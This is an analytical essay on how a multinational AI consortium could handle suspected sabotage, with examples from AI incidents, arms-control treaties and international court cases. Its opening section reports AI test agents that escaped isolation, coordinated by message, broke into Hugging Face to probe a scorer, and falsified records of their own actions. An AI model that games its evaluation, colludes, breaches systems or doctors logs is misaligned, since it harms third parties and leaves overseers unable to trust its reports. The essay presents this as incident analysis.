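In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion "end to end". Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why the agents had done it.

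METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to a test of hacking skill. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

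The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified passages, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Someone who saw only outward signs, such as doctored records and a coordinated break-in, could reasonably have suspected a hostile intelligence service. METR could reach a different conclusion because it had the agents' written reasoning. Investigators seldom have a comparable record of a human suspect's thinking. Falsified transcripts make this evidence less reliable, but METR saw only small-scale falsification, which suggests that its main findings are sound.

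The investigation had other limits. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents it called "often-unreliable" for much of the reading. Its data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important was removed without a note in the text. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI published its own report the same day but still left some matters undisclosed, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

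Both companies in this case were American. After OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government system, Channel 4 News asked Chinese experts about incidents like these. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought such an incident would be more dangerous between countries that distrust each other, because people would not know what was really happening: "Is it really something wrong with the AI model or some deliberate action?" Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI said the United States and China needed a channel through which each could convince the other that its agents had acted on their own.

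The more often agents really do act on their own, the more believable that explanation becomes, even from a government that ordered an attack.

### DeepSeek's less secure code

The case closest to the dispute between Members A and B involves DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike gave it 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer, which had no bearing on the task. One version, for example, said the code was for a bank in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

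CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that 19% of the model's code was vulnerable when the prompt contained no political triggers, and 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the exact figure is 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan.

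CrowdStrike may have overstated the size of the effect. Each version of the description produced only 250 answers, and the largest of many measured differences is usually partly due to luck. Another AI model judged whether the code was secure. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human reviewer on vulnerable code 91% of the time. Random mistakes by that model would tend to hide a difference between customers. But if its input also included the political wording and it rated those answers more harshly as a result, it could have created a difference. CrowdStrike reports that several of the differences were statistically significant, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

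CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, though someone who already distrusted China might take this for deliberate tampering. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values had accidentally taught it to treat certain names as bad, and that this had affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike also said it did not have enough information to determine the cause. VentureBeat, by contrast, wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese rules. Another possible explanation is that a model trained to avoid a subject may simply do worse work whenever that subject comes up.

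If CrowdStrike is right, a model can be worse at protecting one group without anyone having planned it. That weakens Member A's best argument, which is that the errors clustered on its own power grid. The argument still has some weight, because one unexplained case isn't enough to tell how often accidents are this selective.

The case also falls between accident and sabotage, because DeepSeek may have chosen the political training without intending the insecure code. A consortium member whose national rules shaped the training data could cause a similar weakness, and its partners would have good reason to be angry even though it had not sabotaged anything.

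### Why the known cases can't give a base rate

The base rate is the share of all anomalies that are sabotage. Dividing the known cases of sabotage by the known anomalies doesn't give this rate, because when sabotage succeeds, engineers record it as a fault or nobody notices it. The former ByteDance colleagues say that when one project's results went wrong in March 2024, nobody suspected a person, and the lead researcher eventually got round the problem with a fresh copy of a file. If the later interference had stopped in June, that episode might still count as a technical fault.

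Suppose AI companies have recorded 1,000 anomalies and proved sabotage in six. If investigators recognise half of all sabotage, there were 12 cases, and the base rate is 1.2%. If they recognise only one case in 25, there were 150 cases, and the base rate is 15%. After its clean tests, Member A would stay in the project if the base rate were 1.2% and leave if it were 15%, but the companies' records would be identical in both situations.

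Misconduct by the models themselves also goes uncounted. OpenAI's agents got into the Australian system in June 2026, but OpenAI did not find out until August. Companies may also keep quiet about what they do find, which is why METR worried about discouraging them from reporting it.

News coverage biases estimates in the other direction. Newspapers report on an intern who attacks his colleagues' work but not on the 419 times that Llama 3's training stopped. A minister who knows the subject from the news will probably overestimate the share of anomalies that are sabotage.

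It's unclear whether to count attacks or the agents involved, which would make the Hugging Face attack either one incident or 700. The agents recruited one another, so counting 700 would exaggerate how often an agent decides by itself to break into something.

Even a perfect count from companies might not apply to a consortium of rivals. A state has more skill than an intern and may have much more to gain, but a consortium would probably vet its staff more carefully than a company vets interns. People who expect sabotage and people who expect accidents can therefore both defend their figures. An accident is the more likely cause of an ordinary crash, given the failure rates, but there is hardly any evidence either way about a selective gap like the one in Member A's grid checks.

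### Records that could settle it

A consortium could start by recording every anomaly, including those its engineers fix without finding the cause. The engineers would have to be allowed to enter "cause unknown". If they must choose between hardware and software, they will record any undetected sabotage as one or the other.

A joint project could also make its training repeatable. In the method described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, the same data arrives at each step of every run, so two runs should produce equivalent checkpoints. If they don't, engineers can look for the machine whose result differs. An error that disappears on other chips probably came from the hardware, while one that returns every time is more likely to be in the data or the code. In that case, the record of who supplied and approved each change matters.

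The Decoder reports that METR wants people investigating misconduct by a model to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the means to rerun the models in similar situations. They should also be able to search the training data to see how often similar incidents happened during training. Retraining a model without part of the data would help show whether that part caused the behaviour. Retraining DeepSeek's model without its political training could test CrowdStrike's explanation in the same way.

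| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | What could still be in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | The error disappears on other chips | Whether someone had interfered with the first machine |
| Mistake in data or code | The error returns on every run and leads to an approved change | Whether the person who made the change meant to do harm |
| Insider | An unauthorised change, or messages that reveal a plan | Whether someone gave the order, or stole the insider's password |
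| The model's own conduct | The model does the same thing again in similar conditions | Whether someone trained it to behave that way |

Staff should not be able to edit these records, and neither should the model, as the agents in OpenAI's test tried to do.

To estimate how much sabotage they miss, the members could plant harmless faults without telling their engineers, as in the blind audits of AI models. If the engineers traced 10 of 40 planted faults to a person, six proven cases among 1,000 anomalies would suggest about 24 cases in total, a base rate of 2.4%. The estimate would be rough with only six proven cases, and it would cover only the kinds of sabotage the members had thought to plant.

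Good records would narrow the range fairly quickly for common faults. If a consortium fully explained 300 anomalies and found no sabotage, it could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 1%. At Llama 3's rate of failure, it would collect 300 in less than six weeks. But most of them would be broken chips and network errors, and a project might only ever see one or two gaps like the one in Member A's grid checks. To learn how often such gaps are sabotage, members would have to pool their records with AI companies and other governments, which would mean telling outsiders where their models had failed.

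## Strategic accusations and whether false ones can be deterred

Until now, Member A has believed its charge against Member B. A strategic accusation, by contrast, is a claim of sabotage that a party makes for advantage without believing it. A state may want a rival's share of the work, an excuse to leave with a copy of the model, or a story to tell voters at home.

Strategic accusations also hurt members who accuse sincerely. Suppose a sincere Member A would accuse Member B in 80% of cases of sabotage and in 10% of cases without it. A's accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises a third member's suspicion of B from 5% to about 30%. If the third member thinks there is a 20% chance that A would accuse B regardless of what happened, the ratio drops to 3 and suspicion rises only to 13.6%, which makes a true warning much easier for the other members to ignore.

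The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can call a formal meeting of all members, which must open within 60 days. According to UN Library Geneva, only Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022 have called one.

### Cuba and the crop pest

On 21 October 1996 an American crop-spraying plane crossed Cuba, with permission, on its way to Colombia to help destroy drug crops. Cuba later complained that the plane had released a cloud of smoke. On 18 December Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that attacks vegetables, in a potato field. By the following June it had infested an estimated 9,000 hectares, according to *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a bulletin from the European plant-health organisation EPPO. Cuba accused the United States of biological warfare.

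The American government replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and made smoke to mark his position. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that the aircraft carried no spraying equipment and that its pesticide tanks held extra fuel. An entomologist told the same newspaper that the insect was already widespread in the Caribbean and Central America, so it could have reached Cuba in other ways.

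According to Cuba's own account, which The Militant printed, farmers sowed the potato field about three weeks after the flight, and officials found the insects there 38 days later. The insects must therefore have lived somewhere else first, which is consistent with their arriving either by aeroplane or on an imported plant.

The members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997, with the British diplomat Ian Soutar in the chair. Cuba asked for an investigation, which the United States opposed, saying it had already answered the charge. The meeting took no vote. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some members wanted more time, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, Soutar said the flight and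 the infestation were both clear but the meeting had not established a causal link between them.

Twelve states then sent written observations. In December Soutar told the members that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", and blamed the technical complexity and the passage of time.

More time would not have helped, because any conclusion needed a consensus that included both Cuba and the United States, as Zanders (2023) points out in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*. The lawyer Jozef Goldblat saw this weakness in 1972, when he wrote that friendly states don't need such consultations and hostile ones can't make them work.

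The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) notes that Cuba could have asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and the United States could have asked for independent genetic tests of the insects. If the insects had matched those on neighbouring islands, ordinary spread would have looked more likely, although an attacker could have collected them there too.

The American government called the charge "deliberate disinformation", but nothing in this record shows that Cuba's leaders thought it was false. A new pest had appeared two months after an unusual flight, and Cuba asked for an investigation that might have disproved the charge. That request is only weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere accuser could have made it expecting the United States to refuse.

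### Russia and the Ukrainian laboratories

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was paying for military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States replied that the work protected public health and kept dangerous germs secure. The work was part of a programme begun after the Soviet collapse to stop weapons and expertise from spreading. Russia had taken part in such cooperation for nearly two decades.

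Russia's dossier grew to more than 300 pages and included documents that it said its forces had captured. Zanders found that many of these supposedly secret papers had been on public websites for years. Ukrainian laboratories had destroyed germ samples on the advice of the World Health Organization, which feared that fighting could release them, but Russia said the laboratories were hiding their work. The UN's disarmament office told the Security Council several times that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia dismissed these assurances by pointing out that the office had no mandate to investigate.

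On 13 June Russia sent the United States a list of questions and asked for answers within ten days. The Americans replied that the attached documents were practically unreadable and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal meeting.

Eighty-nine members took part in that meeting, which opened on 26 August and continued from 5 to 9 September. Ukraine and the United States answered Russia's questions, and 42 members gave their views. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) states only that the members reached no consensus on the outcome.

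Russia then became the first member of the treaty to complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed a commission of the Council's 15 members, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, to report by 30 November. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Because the proposal fell short of the nine votes it needed, the three votes against did not count as vetoes, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains.

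The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022) records the reasons members gave in the debate. Mexico objected that no state could be "judge and jury" of an independent commission. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to justify a closer look, before any formal investigation. Norway said that Russia had not complained in good faith, and that Norway was abstaining to protect future sincere requests. China replied that an investigation was reasonable because some of Russia's questions had not been fully answered.

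This case offers more evidence about motive than Cuba's. In May Russia's ambassador used the laboratories to justify the invasion. At the September meeting the Russian delegation kept raising new issues. On the first day of that week, before the other members had spoken, delegates discovered that the Russians were already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. One diplomat told Zanders that Russia had no interest in the answers.

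This suggests that the delegation did not come to the meeting to learn anything. It doesn't show what Russia's leaders believed, since a government convinced of the charge might also have expected a hostile meeting and prepared for it. Zanders has advised the Belgian and EU delegations, and the diplomats he cites spoke anonymously, so his account comes from one side of the dispute. But the public documents and the refusal to send legible copies count against Russia no matter who reports them.

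Russia lost some credibility by making the claims, but the treaty provided for no penalty. In August 2023 Russia submitted its questions again and noted that nothing limits how often a member may start the procedure. The dispute also harmed other members. At the end of 2022, a conference to review the treaty could not agree on a final declaration, partly because Russia refused to acknowledge the outcomes of the meeting and the vote. Several developing countries also worried that such accusations would discredit ordinary scientific cooperation, and members of a consortium would share that worry.

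### China and Nvidia's H20 chips

A government can also make a technical accusation outside any treaty. The American company Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with US export rules. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025, and in mid-July Nvidia said it expected to resume them. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, hidden ways to access or control it from outside.

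The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. In a blog post the next week, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that adding such features would help hackers.

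Like Member B, Nvidia could not show that there was nothing to find. Huawei had at least been able to offer Britain a centre where inspectors could examine its equipment.

News agencies reported in August that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, and that Nvidia had told some suppliers to pause work on it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The alleged backdoors may not explain much of that fall. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, and the US government had demanded 15% of the revenue in return for export licences.

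China had reasons to want fewer H20 sales whether or not it believed the charge. Its own chipmakers would gain customers. In July the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said that America wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, which would make any government think about buying elsewhere. An account linked to Chinese state media complained in August that the H20 was neither green nor advanced nor safe, and only the last complaint is about backdoors. But American lawmakers had proposed a tracking law, so a regulator could have sincerely worried about what the chips contained. China's commercial interest is a reason to examine the claim carefully, but it doesn't show that the regulator disbelieved it.

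### How treaties filter requests for inspection

Two other arms treaties let a member request an inspection of another's territory, and both try to keep members from abusing that right. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* allows challenge inspections at any site in a member state. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) allows on-site inspections to determine whether a nuclear explosion has occurred. Under both treaties, an executive council of member states considers the request.

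| | Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | On-site inspection (nuclear tests) |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed | Three-quarters of all council members to block it | 30 of 51 council members to approve it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Basis for the request | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring stations or a state's own lawful technical monitoring |
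| Possible penalty for abuse | The accuser pays some of the cost | The accuser pays for the preparations, or loses for a time its right to request inspections or to sit on the council |

Negotiators call the first kind of rule a red-light procedure and the second a green-light one. Klotz and Sims discuss both in *The BWC* as options for the biological treaty, and warn that abstentions can decide the result when the required share is a share of the whole council. Suppose half of a council thinks a request is justified and half thinks it is malicious. The inspectors would go in under the chemical rule, because fewer than three-quarters of the council voted to stop them, but not under the nuclear rule, because the request would have only 25 or 26 of the 30 votes it needs.

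A red-light rule suits a danger that grows while members argue, and it makes it hard for a guilty state's friends to protect it. It also lets an accuser force an inspection of a rival's site with little support, and the inspectors may see secrets unrelated to the charge. The chemical treaty limits this risk by letting the inspected state shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the treaty. The nuclear treaty has a similar rule and also gives the accused up to 72 hours to explain itself before the council votes.

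The nuclear treaty's requirement for technical evidence would probably be the more useful filter for a consortium. Member A would have to point to something its partners could examine, such as the 400 examples, before anyone searched Member B's servers. But the requirement would do little against an accuser that used a real anomaly as a pretext, and large training runs produce many anomalies.

Nobody knows how well either set of rules deters abuse. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the test ban treaty has not entered into force. Fear of penalties may have deterred false accusations, but states with sincere suspicions may also have kept quiet because they doubted that inspectors would find anything.

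### What a false accuser stands to lose

A simple model shows why penalties alone are unlikely to work. Suppose a strategic accuser gains *G* from its accusation and pays a fine *F* with probability *r*, the chance that others can prove its bad faith. It does better to accuse when

*G* > *r* × *F*

If nobody can disprove the claim, the chance *r* that a false accuser is caught and fined is small. Suppose, for illustration, that the accuser gains *G* = $1 billion and *r* is 5%. The fine *F* must then exceed *G*/*r*, or $20 billion, to deter the accuser.

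No consortium could collect such a fine. In the earlier example, staying in the project with an honest partner was worth $3 billion to Member A, so A would leave rather than pay more than that. With *r* at 5%, a fine of $3 billion deters only accusations worth less than $150 million. A deposit would be easier to collect, but few states would risk $20 billion on their rivals' judgement.

Reducing what the accuser gains is more practical. If a charge led directly to Member B's suspension, Member A might take over B's contracts and influence. If it led only to an inquiry and the quarantine of a suspect checkpoint, the accuser's gain, *G*, might fall from 10 to 1. The fine would then have to exceed only 20, or $2 billion, which a member might pay to stay in the project.

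The members can also raise *r*. It is hard to prove that a government disbelieved its own claim, but easier to prove that it forged a log or left out its engineers' report that the fault was an accident. If the accuser had to give an investigator, in confidence, its evidence and its own experts' assessment, *r* might rise to 20%. With *G* at 1, a fine above $500 million would then be enough.

An accusation may be worth making for its effect on voters at home, however the other members of the consortium respond. A rule that kept charges confidential until the investigator reported would reduce this political benefit, though a determined accuser could leak them. The meeting on Russia's claims was private, but Russia had been giving press briefings about them since March.

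An accuser also loses credibility, even if nobody proves bad faith. If partners come to think there is a 50% chance that Member A would accuse B whatever the facts, the likelihood ratio of A's next accusation falls from 8 to about 1.6. This matters to a state that expects to need its partners' belief later, but it won't restrain one that is about to leave.

### Whether penalties would silence honest members

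A fine may also deter a member with a genuine concern. After the fault, Member A put the probability of sabotage at 13.6%, more than twice its leaving threshold, so it had good reason to speak up even though it thought B was probably innocent. If an inquiry could prove 60% of real sabotage, A's accusation would have about an 8% chance of success. A $2.1 billion fine for every failed accusation would then cost A an expected $1.9 billion.

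Member A might well say nothing and leave. The others would then lose a partner without hearing about the fault, and any real saboteur would be less likely to be caught. A small state that depended on the project would be even worse off, because it could neither afford the fine nor easily leave.

The reply is that a consortium should punish only proven bad faith. A member that made a sincere but mistaken accusation would then pay nothing unless the investigator wrongly found bad faith. If the chance of that error were 0.5%, the same $2.1 billion fine would cost Member A an expected $10.5 million. A strategic accuser with a 5% chance of exposure would expect to pay $105 million, slightly more than the $100 million it stood to gain when *G* was 1.

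The treaties similarly provide for penalties when an inspection request was frivolous or abusive. A request is not necessarily either just because the inspection finds nothing. Under the test ban treaty, it is also harder to punish an accuser than to refuse its request. Twenty-two of the 51 council members can stop an inspection by not voting for it, but a penalty appears to need 34 votes, the usual two-thirds majority for matters of substance.

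A rule that doesn't punish accusers for honest mistakes also protects those who lie convincingly. Secret evidence makes the problem worse, because a member that refuses to show an intercepted message may have invented it. An investigator who could ask to read such messages in confidence would catch some of the fabrications.

Both treaties let a council of states decide whether an accuser acted in bad faith, and a powerful suspect may have more allies on the council than its accuser. In a small consortium, Member B and an ally might even press for a fine on Member A. An independent investigator, like the OPCW's attribution team, would be a safer judge of bad faith than a vote among the members.

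### Evidence on how common such claims are

Two formal meetings in the history of the biological weapons treaty are far too few to estimate how often states make strategic accusations. They also leave out private exchanges between governments, which the treaty doesn't require them to report. Sincere worries may be more likely to be settled privately, since a state that only wants an answer has less need to raise the matter in public.

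Counting false accusations would not show how many accusations were strategic. A state can believe a false charge, as Cuba may have done, or make a charge it thinks is false but that happens to be true. Researchers would need to know both what happened and what the accuser believed at the time.

The best evidence of whether an accuser believed its charge would be its own earlier records, such as laboratory results, intelligence assessments and instructions to diplomats. If its experts had reported an accident and ministers then announced sabotage, that would be close to proof that the government did not believe the charge. Governments seldom release such papers while the dispute still matters. Former officials may testify sooner, but they often have their own motives for speaking.

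Behaviour provides weaker evidence. Sincere accusations should mostly follow anomalies, whoever benefits, while strategic ones should cluster before budget votes, elections and contract awards. A sincere accuser should also be more willing to accept a test that could disprove the accusation, and to withdraw the accusation if it does. Each sign has innocent exceptions, so they would be more useful for comparing many accusations than for judging one.

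A consortium could collect better evidence about its own members. When making a charge, each accuser could give the investigator a sealed copy of its internal assessment to open after an agreed number of years. If the investigator opened 30 of these assessments and found no bad faith, the members could be about 95% confident that fewer than one accusation in ten was strategic. A government could still write a false assessment, but it would have to involve its own experts in the lie, and any of them might later talk.

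## Who should have to prove what, and to what standard

Even if every accusation were sincere, the members would have to decide how to respond with incomplete evidence. Their rules have to set both the burden and the standard of proof. The right standard depends on the planned response, because wrongly shelving a checkpoint does much less harm than wrongly expelling a state.

### The threshold for acting

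Let *p* be the probability that a claim of tampering is true. Let *Ci* be the cost of acting against an innocent member, and *Cm* the cost of not acting on real tampering. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *Ci*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *Cm*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *Ci*/(*Ci* + *Cm*)

This is the reasoning behind the leaving threshold, applied to a decision that the members take together. The costs in the table are illustrative.

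| Decision | What has to be probable enough | *Ci* | *Cm* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a checkpoint | Someone tampered with it | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Expel Member B after the quarantine | B's government was behind it | 50 | 5 | 91% |

*Cm* is lower for expulsion because quarantine has already taken the suspect checkpoint out of use, so a saboteur who stays can cause only new harm. If expulsion were the only measure available, *Cm* might be 25, and the threshold would fall to 67%. Quarantine therefore lets the members demand stronger proof before they expel anyone.

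The two decisions also depend on different claims. In the invented dispute, tampering was 57% likely (0.95 × 0.6), but B's government was only 40% likely to be responsible. On those figures, the members should quarantine the checkpoint and keep Member B.

Expulsion would take much more evidence. In the other version of the dispute, suspicion of B was 7.3% after the clean tests. To raise it to 91%, the members would need new evidence about 127 times more probable if B is guilty than if it is innocent.

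That is close to an old legal ideal. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) quotes the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If he meant that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go free, his standard requires a probability of guilt of at least 10/11, or 91%. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, which gives 99%.

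Once a dispute has begun, the members won't agree on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If Member A counts only its own losses, it may put the harm of expelling an innocent B at 10 instead of 50, which lowers its threshold for expulsion to 67%. The members would do better to set the standards before training starts, when no state knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

They should also write the standards down, because people don't seem to apply this formula by instinct. Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* reports an experiment in which bystanders could punish people suspected of taking from others. Better evidence changed how often the bystanders punished, but the size of the sanction and the amount of harm did not. Ministers who behaved the same way would want about as much proof for a quarantine as for an expulsion.

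With a threshold as low as 4.8%, a member should be able to demand a quarantine only after an anomaly that other members can reproduce. Member A put the chance that B was a saboteur at 5% before anything had gone wrong. Without the requirement, a nervous member could use a figure like that to demand the quarantine of every checkpoint, and the loss would be the whole project instead of 1.

A high standard for expulsion does not keep the accuser in the project either. Member A leaves once its suspicion passes 6%, so when suspicion is between 6% and 91%, the consortium must keep B and may lose A. To keep both, it has to reduce the harm A fears while the suspicion is unresolved.

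### Punishing on unreliable evidence

The formula treats the harm of punishing an innocent member as a known figure. Grechenig and colleagues measured part of that harm in Bonn in 2009, with 192 participants, mostly students, in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the group received 1.6 in total but the giver got back only 0.4.

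Players then saw a report of what each of the others had given. Depending on the group, a report was always accurate, or had a 10% or 50% chance of being a random wrong number. In most groups, players could then pay one token to take three away from anyone they chose. The table includes results from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, in which reports were accurate and nobody could punish.

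| Could players punish? | Accurate reports | Average contribution (of 20) | Chances to punish that players took | Share of possible gains, rounds 1–5 | Share of possible gains, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100% | 16.8 | 12.8% | 42% | 69% |
| Yes | 90% | 16.4 | 17.5% | 48% | 44% |
| Yes | 50% | 11.3 | 25.2% | 12% | 8% |
| No | 50% | 8.8 | – | 54% | 34% |
| No | 100% | 9.2 | – | 55% | 37% |

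Grechenig and colleagues found that players punished about twice as often when half the reports were wrong, though each punishment was slightly milder. The researchers had expected people to punish less when they couldn't trust the reports. When half the reports were wrong, a player who gave all 20 tokens had a 58% chance, in any round, of appearing to at least one partner to have given fewer than ten.

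For each point of punishment, players who had given less than the average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while players who had given the average or more cut theirs by about 0.5. This second group reacted in much the same way however reliable the reports were, so doubtful evidence didn't make them more forgiving of undeserved punishment.

When half the reports were wrong, contributions were somewhat higher with punishment than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players who could punish also earned less, averaging 31.2 tokens a round compared with 35.3 for players who could not. When 90% of reports were accurate, contributions stayed high, but punishment used up so much of the gain that in the second half these groups did not do significantly better than groups without punishment.

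Grechenig and colleagues conclude that where information is poor, it is probably best to demand a high standard of proof or allow no sanctions at all. They also think mild sanctions are a bad compromise, because they are too weak to discipline the guilty and still antagonise the innocent. Unlike a fine, a quarantine protects the members from a bad checkpoint even if it changes nobody's behaviour. But the argument against mild sanctions also applies to a quarantine if Member B sees it as a punishment and starts to hold back its data.

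The players had no way to investigate, talk or agree on a standard before they punished, and the worst thing any of them could do was keep 20 tokens. An AI consortium has better ways to find out what happened and much more to lose if it lets a saboteur stay.

There is also evidence against setting the standard too high. Sousa (2010) found in a similar game that sanctions could not promote cooperation if players who contributed little were rarely punished. Harsher penalties may not compensate for rare punishment, since the potential offenders in Baumann and Friehe's experiment responded strongly to the likelihood of punishment but not to its severity. If governments behave the same way, a consortium that can rarely prove sabotage won't deter it by threatening expulsion, and will have to rely on lesser charges that it can prove.

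### Mines in the Corfu Channel

International judges have already faced a case in which the accused state controlled most of the evidence. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel the British navy had earlier swept and found clear. Sailors died, and Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (1949).

Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, or that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, or that Albania must at least have known about them. It offered almost no evidence for the first claim and supported the second with a witness who said he had seen mines loaded onto Yugoslav ships. The Court said that such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

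Britain won on the third claim. The Court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens in its waters, so the burden of proof stayed with Britain. But a victim can rarely get direct proof from territory that another state controls. The Court therefore let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences drawn from it left "no room for reasonable doubt".

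Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. When it learned of the minefield, it protested about the British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. The Court also sent experts to the coast, where observers at one lookout post saw and heard a small blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night. The experts estimated that the minelayers would have needed at least two hours and would have come as close as 500 metres to the shore.

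The judges held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to five, because it must have known of the mines and had not warned the ships. They never established who had laid the mines. One dissenting judge, Milovan Zoričić, objected that the experts had assumed normal lookouts and normal weather, although nobody knew which night the minelayers had come.

Member A could make a similar argument if Member B's own quality checks had flagged the errors in the grid data and B had delivered the data without telling its partners. The consortium could then hold B responsible for failing to warn them, regardless of who planted the examples. This is a less serious charge than sabotage, but the members have a realistic chance of proving it.

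Britain also lost part of the case. Its navy had swept the channel that November against Albania's wishes, and Britain argued that it had to secure the mines before anyone removed them. The judges unanimously found that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although their findings relied on what it had uncovered. By the same reasoning, Member A should not break into the contractor's servers to save the logs. A needs a right of access that B has already accepted.

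### Fully conclusive evidence

Almost sixty years later, the Court set out its standard for the gravest charges in a case Bosnia had brought against Serbia over genocide in the war of the 1990s. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), both such charges and the claim that a particular state was responsible need evidence that is "fully conclusive". For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the Court required "a high level of certainty".

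The judges considered what had happened separately from what the perpetrators had intended. They found overwhelming evidence of mass killings across Bosnia, but they found proof of intent to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group, in whole or in part, only for the massacre at Srebrenica. Bosnia argued that the pattern of atrocities showed this intent everywhere, but the Court replied that a pattern was enough only if it could point to nothing else. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not for committing it.

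Member A's best evidence is the cluster of errors on its own power grid. That is also a pattern, and it would fail this test because it has an innocent explanation. Sabotage of a model is a far less serious charge than genocide, so a consortium could reasonably ask for less proof. Other bodies do, including the chemical weapons investigators, who need only "reasonable grounds" but don't decide the penalty.

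### Acting when inspectors can't rule it out

Nuclear inspectors work under a rule much less favourable to the accused. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the agency's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The negotiators chose this wording because they doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion.

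A state can therefore be reported to the Security Council even if nobody has shown that it cheated. According to the IAEA, the rule also covers cases where technical problems prevent the check, and those problems may not be the state's fault.

The Board has to consider how much assurance the inspections have provided, and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson adds that the Board can't treat an unknown purpose as proof of diversion, and that diversion has to be more likely than not. It is unclear exactly how this fits with a rule about what inspectors cannot verify, and Carlson notes that "diversion" and "non-compliance" still have no accepted definitions.

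Failing to declare nuclear material shifts the burden onto the state, which must then show that the failure had nothing to do with weapons. States can meet this burden. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–08 had both failed to make required declarations, and the IAEA Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance. Carlson says poor training and weak regulation were evident in both countries.

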